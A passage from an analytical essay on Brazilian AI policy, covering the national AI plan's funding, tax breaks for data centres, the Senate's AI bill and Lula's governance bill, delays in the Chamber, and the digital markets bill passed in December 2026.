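| Private sector | 1.06 |
| State-owned companies | 0.43 |
| Other | 0.36 |

More than half is therefore credit, which helps only if companies want to borrow. The ministry also marks the R$2.90 billion from the federal budget as a projection, subject to confirmation in each year's budget. TikTok's planned data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará is a $10 billion project, more than twice the size of the whole plan. The plan might produce good Portuguese-language models and useful public services, but it is too small to free Brazil from foreign suppliers.

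The case for national AI is an argument for investment, not a guide to protecting people from the resulting systems. A Brazilian model can discriminate as easily as an American one. The state's own plans also raise the question of protection. At the launch, Lula said the government possibly held the most important database the country had ever had, and he criticised how far agencies kept their information apart, according to *Governo mira a independência tecnológica com o Plano Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*, an article by Serpro, the federal data-processing company. Combining those records could improve public services, but keeping them separate also protects privacy. A government that combines them has a greater need for rules on how officials use AI, whoever owns the computers.

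### Tax breaks for foreign data centres

AI needs data centres, and in September 2025 Lula's government offered tax breaks to companies that build them in Brazil. The scheme, Redata, aimed to reduce dependence on digital services "provided abroad", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). The government argued that more than 60% of Brazilian data was processed abroad because of high costs at home. The finance minister, Fernando Haddad, had said in August that the country's "data sovereignty" was a problem that needed immediate attention.

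To qualify, companies had to reserve 10% of capacity for the domestic market, invest the equivalent of 2% of their equipment spending in Brazil's digital industry, run entirely on renewable energy, and meet limits on water and power use. The government estimated the lost revenue at R$7.5 billion.

Critics objected to the scheme before its launch. In May 2025 Carlos Afonso, a pioneer of the Brazilian internet, told IPS (2025) that its most serious fault was that it would subsidise data centres for big tech. Tech Policy Press argued that the policy would deepen dependence on Silicon Valley without letting domestic companies compete on equal terms, and openDemocracy's *South America’s sovereignty is being lost in Big Tech’s clouds* (2025) said that little remained of the AI plan's original goal. After the launch, three Brazilian groups, Idec, IP.rec and Lapin, accused the government of "a serious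 inconsistency" for invoking sovereignty while handing natural resources to big tech. They also warned of water shortages and higher energy bills. In Ceará an Indigenous group was going to court over the TikTok project, saying that nobody had consulted them. Lula met TikTok's chief executive the day before defending digital regulation at the UN in September 2025.

The critics' best point is that storing data in Brazil does not by itself give Brazil control over it. Sérgio Amadeu, a professor at the Federal University of ABC, told Martins that technology companies encourage people to confuse sovereignty with the location of data. A US company can run a server in Ceará from California, and under the Cloud Act a US court can order the company to hand over the data stored there. Redata could therefore reduce Brazil's reliance on services provided from abroad without reducing its reliance on foreign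 companies.

The government can partly reply that the scheme somewhat strengthens Brazil's ability to enforce its laws, which is one sense of sovereignty, because Brazilian courts can reach equipment on Brazilian soil. Local firms also gain some nearby capacity. Brazil lacks the money to build on this scale alone, and turning foreign investors away would leave the data abroad. That is a reason to admit them, but whether to subsidise them depends on what Brazil gets in return. A 10% quota lets companies use the other 90% for customers elsewhere and does little to create Brazilian competitors.

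Congress let the original provisional measure lapse without a vote. José Guimarães, then the government's leader in the Chamber, reintroduced its contents as a bill, which became Law 15.504 in September 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The law suspends taxes on equipment for five years and keeps the clean-energy condition and a quota for the Brazilian market, as Correio do Povo's *Entenda o que muda com a lei que dá incentivos fiscais* explains. The government expects to forgo R$5.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years. The total of R$7.2 billion is more than the AI plan's grants from the national science fund and about two and a half times the plan's direct funding from the federal budget.

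## What did Lula's government do about the bill?

The government wrote the data-centre tax breaks itself, but its position on the AI bill is less clear. Some officials praised the bill, while others reportedly helped weaken it. The main evidence of Lula's own view is what he sent to Congress.

### Who endorsed the bill?

No known statement by Lula from 2023 to 2025 endorses PL 2338/2023 by name. He may have praised it at some minor event, but he left it out when he listed Brazil's digital laws at the UN in September 2025. On 18 November 2024, three weeks before the Senate vote, he told G20 leaders in Rio that it was key to build governance that "maximises the opportunities and mitigates the risks" of AI. That goal would fit almost any AI law, including one much weaker than the bill. Jonas Valente and Helena Martins, two researchers who favoured a strict bill, quote the line in an opinion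 article for the newspaper Brasil de Fato.

Lula's party, the PT, was more specific in a July 2024 note, which Lula did not sign. The PT (2024) named the bill, said it brought "significant advances", and approved of its basis in rights and its risk tiers. The party also warned that harmful practices could become irreversible without adequate rules.

The science minister, Luciana Santos, defended regulating AI at a hearing of the Senate's science committee in April 2024 (Soares, 2024). That did not necessarily mean she supported this bill, which was still in the Senate's AI committee. Marina Pita, a director in the Presidency's communication secretariat, endorsed it more clearly after the Senate had finished with the bill, telling the Chamber that the Senate "did a good job". Her slides, *Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, refer to the bill by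 number.

### The negotiations of November 2024

According to Valente and Helena Martins, the government discreetly helped the bill advance for much of 2024, in a "curious alliance" with the bill's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, a member of Bolsonaro's party. The Senate's AI committee then tried and failed to vote on Gomes's report. The two researchers blame lobbying by technology companies and the industry confederation, the CNI, as well as resistance from the right.

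The companies' main objection was that digital rules hold back innovation and the businesses that depend on it. The CNI agreed and also wanted to remove the protections for workers. Platforms and Bolsonaro's allies focused on social networks' duties over content that automated systems display or recommend. A Senado Federal report on the amendments records that Senator Marcos Rogério wanted to take copyright out of the bill because he considered it too complex for a general debate about AI. Senator Laércio Oliveira wanted three seats for business confederations in the SIA, the bill's network of regulators, so that it would include people with market experience.

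Valente and Helena Martins write that the government changed its position in late November. The economic ministries and the ministry of industry and trade joined the talks, and the government began to back a longer list of exceptions and a closed list of high-risk uses, both of which would have weakened the bill. Regulators could not have added to the closed list, so any dangerous use that companies invented later would have escaped the strictest duties until Congress amended the law.

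The text that the committee heard on 28 November contained many more exceptions. It allowed simplified duties for projects that encourage innovation in production, serve the public interest or meet the priorities of industrial and science policy. These categories are so broad that a company building software for Brazilian hospitals or farms could plausibly claim to fit one. The text did not include the closed list, so regulators kept their power to add high-risk uses. Workers lost the provisions on mass layoffs and a guarantee of human review when automated decisions affect them, though the bill's rights for people affected by high-risk systems still covered hiring and firing.

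It is uncertain how far the ministries were responsible. Valente and Helena Martins name no official, cite no ministry document, and say only that business was "possibly" guiding the ministries. Zanatta and Rielli also use "possibly" when describing the government's role. The government may also have had its own reasons. Four months earlier it had launched an AI plan that depended heavily on Brazilian companies borrowing and building, and an exception for industrial policy would suit that plan. The exception for innovation borrows its wording from Brazil's Innovation Law of 2004. A year after the exception appeared, Lula's governance bill used nearly the same words to describe a task for a new council. This shows that the government shared the aim, but not who drafted the exception, since anyone can copy from a statute.

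Pita, who worked for the Presidency and not for an economic ministry, gave an official defence of the result in her slides. She said that the Senate had listened to many sectors, that the text had become more flexible and better suited to Brazil, and that it encouraged innovation, partly through lighter rules for small companies. Her argument is reasonable for exemptions based on size, because a ten-person firm cannot afford a compliance department. But it does not justify the exceptions for public-interest and industrial projects, which under the November wording could also help a very large company.

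The bill's supporters disagreed about how much the changes had weakened it. Paula Guedes, of the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato (2024) that the text secured the minimum for safe use of AI and that the Chamber should consider further amendments. Fernandes, a researcher interviewed for the same article, called its controls only "partially sufficient", saying that too much had moved out of the high-risk category or changed from a rule into a "good practice".

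Others defended the whole bill against the charge that it would hold Brazil back. Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) pointed out that Gomes and the Senate had debated and improved it for a year and a half. They wrote that Brazil needed a robust response because AI could worsen its inequalities and deepen its dependence on foreign technology. Mendes had helped lead the commission of jurists that drafted the bill, so she was partly defending her own work. The point about inequality is good, since testing hiring or benefits software can catch discrimination before it hurts anyone. The point about dependence is weaker, because requiring software to be tested does not create Brazilian companies to write it.

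### The governance bill

On 8 December 2025, almost exactly a year after the Senate vote, Lula sent Congress an AI bill of his own, PL 6237/2025 (the governance bill). Its text appears in *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), a request for a legal opinion from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers. According to The Brazilian Report's *Lula presents Congress with AI bill*, the governance bill was an attempt to settle a growing institutional dispute and left "the most sensitive restrictions" to the AI bill.

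The problem was reserved initiative, which left the ANPD's role and the two new panels open to challenge because a senator had proposed them. Lula could propose them safely, but he also took the opportunity to redesign them:

| Body | Senate's AI bill | Lula's governance bill |
|---|---|---|
| CBIA | None | A council of the heads of up to five ministries and the ANPD, which sets AI policy and approves guidelines for regulators |
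| ANPD | Coordinates the SIA and regulates activities without their own regulator | Writes binding general rules and regulates activities without their own regulator, following the council's guidelines |
| CRIA | A council for cooperation among regulators | An advisory committee drawn from civil society and business |
| CECIA | A committee of scientists and experts | An advisory committee of experts independent of the regulated sectors |

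The biggest change is the council of ministers, the CBIA. In the Senate's design the ANPD coordinated the system, but in Lula's it has one seat on a council where ministers could hold the other five. The council must consult the other bodies before it approves guidelines, but it does not have to follow their advice. It can also require regulators to consider updating the list of high-risk uses. Article 9 lets regulators decide when to relax or waive a company's duties, but they must follow the council's guidelines.

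There is a case for this, because health, banking and telecoms regulators could easily give companies conflicting instructions, and elected politicians should probably settle disputes about national policy. But it would make the regulators less independent, since a government that wants an AI industry would have a say in how strictly they treat that industry. The bill does not name the five, so the ministries that reportedly sought exceptions in 2024 could sit on the council.

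Businesses also gain influence, though less than Oliveira had wanted. The new CRIA, which can only advise, includes representatives of industry, especially companies that use AI, alongside people affected by AI. The worker protections return in a mild form. The council must develop guidelines to reduce job losses, support collective bargaining and promote training, but these do not stop an employer from replacing staff.

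Lula's own themes are easier to find in this bill than in the AI bill. The council's first task is to set policies that promote economic development, "digital sovereignty" and social inclusion. Federal bodies may encourage local production of components, cloud services and AI models, including models suited to Brazil's language and culture. The bill also connects AI to his complaint about concentration by requiring regulators to pass information relevant to competition law to Cade, the competition authority. When Cade investigates concrete signs of a breach, it may order developers of high-risk systems to give it access to their training data.

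Lula's governance bill cannot replace the AI bill. It lets the ANPD and sector regulators define "new" high-risk uses, so it relies on the AI bill's list of existing ones. If only the governance bill became law, the ANPD would have authority over hiring software, but a rejected job applicant would not gain the AI bill's rights to an explanation and a human review.

Lula could have sent the governance bill much sooner, because the Senate's text of the AI bill had named the ANPD since 2024 and the Chamber had held that text since March 2025. Lawmakers were rushing to finalise the AI bill when the governance bill arrived, according to The Brazilian Report, but they turned out to have plenty of time.

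### The Chamber waits

The Chamber gave the AI bill to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from the Progressistas party, as rapporteur. In early June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, still hoped for a committee vote by 9 June and a floor vote by the end of the month. He said freedom could be combined with "a type of accountability", according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026).

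On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. He told reporters that Ribeiro had not finished his report and that the Chamber needed to talk to the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*; Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). The Senate would have to consider any changes the Chamber made. Motta also mentioned a blocked agenda, the usual effect of an overdue urgent bill.

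By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) warned that companies would have no general AI law in the meantime, although the electoral court's demanding rules for the 2026 campaign applied immediately.

The government kept taking part in the debate. On 3 August Pita, by then deputy head of the Presidency's communication secretariat, and Marcos Alves de Souza, from the culture ministry's copyright department, attended a discussion of the bill at Congress's advisory council on communications. The speakers broadly agreed that the law should protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). Sérgio Branco, of the Institute for Technology and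 Society in Rio, supported transparency about training data but worried that heavy requirements could discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said the council was still waiting for the special committee's report.

Lula's poor relations with the Senate may have caused much of the delay. In *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições* (2026), Bitencourt and the columnist Guilherme Amado blame a quarrel between Lula and the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre. The Senate had rejected Jorge Messias, Lula's nominee for the Supreme Court, and Motta reportedly saw no point in hurrying the AI bill while relations were so bad. Lula and Alcolumbre made up shortly before the elections, and one unnamed person close to the government expected the bill to move again.

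This explanation fits Motta's public remark about needing to talk to the Senate, but it covers only the period after the Senate rejected Messias. Ribeiro's unfinished report was a separate problem. If Bitencourt and Amado are correct, Lula had more influence over the bill than his formal powers suggest, but in this case that influence worked against the bill.

On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The rapporteur has to deal with the attached proposals as well as the main bill. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, after Lula's re-election, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). There was no sign of a vote by early December.

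### Two measures that moved faster

The child online safety law shows that a senator's bill can move faster than this. Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed it in 2022. In August 2025 an influencer's video about the sexual exploitation of children on social networks caused a national outcry, and both houses passed the bill that month. Lula signed it on 17 September. It requires social networks to link the accounts of children under 16 to those of a parent or guardian, and it gives the ANPD powers of its own, which the governance bill expressly preserves.

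The law passed quickly in large part because the public was angry. Parents could easily see whom it protected and from what. The AI bill has no comparable group of supporters, because people unfairly rejected for a job by a program may never know it. The bill also covers copyright, hiring, policing and medical software, so many more industries have a reason to object.

The digital markets bill is a better test of the government's own effort because, unlike the AI bill, the government wrote it. Both bills faced powerful companies and a divided Congress. The finance and justice ministries wrote the digital markets bill with the Presidency's communication secretariat, after collecting about 300 contributions from 72 participants, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. They drew on recent laws in Germany, Japan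 and Britain, and Lula sent the bill to Congress in September 2025.

It would create a new department in Cade to supervise the largest platforms. A corporate group could qualify if it earns more than R$50 billion a year worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil, but Cade would also have to show, among other things, that the group has substantial market power, controls large amounts of data and has other businesses depending on it. Cade would then set any duties for the group in a separate case. It could, for example, require a phone maker to allow rival app stores or forbid a search engine from favouring its own services.

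Opposition parties, several centrist parties and the technology companies resisted the bill (Abrão, 2026, *Câmara aprova projeto que amplia poder estatal sobre big techs*). On 17 November 2026, Motta said that the vote would probably wait until the following week while negotiations continued (Vilanova, 2026, *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*). The Chamber passed the bill on 3 December by 311 votes to 160, with two abstentions.

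Deputies also voted down several attempts to weaken it. Bia Kicis, from Bolsonaro's party, wanted to let Cade designate a company for special rules only after convicting it of a competition offence. Lucas Redecker wanted Congress to have the final word on each designation, which would have encouraged companies to lobby deputies case by case. Adriana Ventura wanted to replace the open list of duties in the government's bill with a closed one, much like the closed list of high-risk uses that the government had reportedly supported for the AI bill two years earlier.

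The digital markets bill reached the Chamber about six months after the AI bill but passed there first. It still needs the Senate's approval, so it is not law either.
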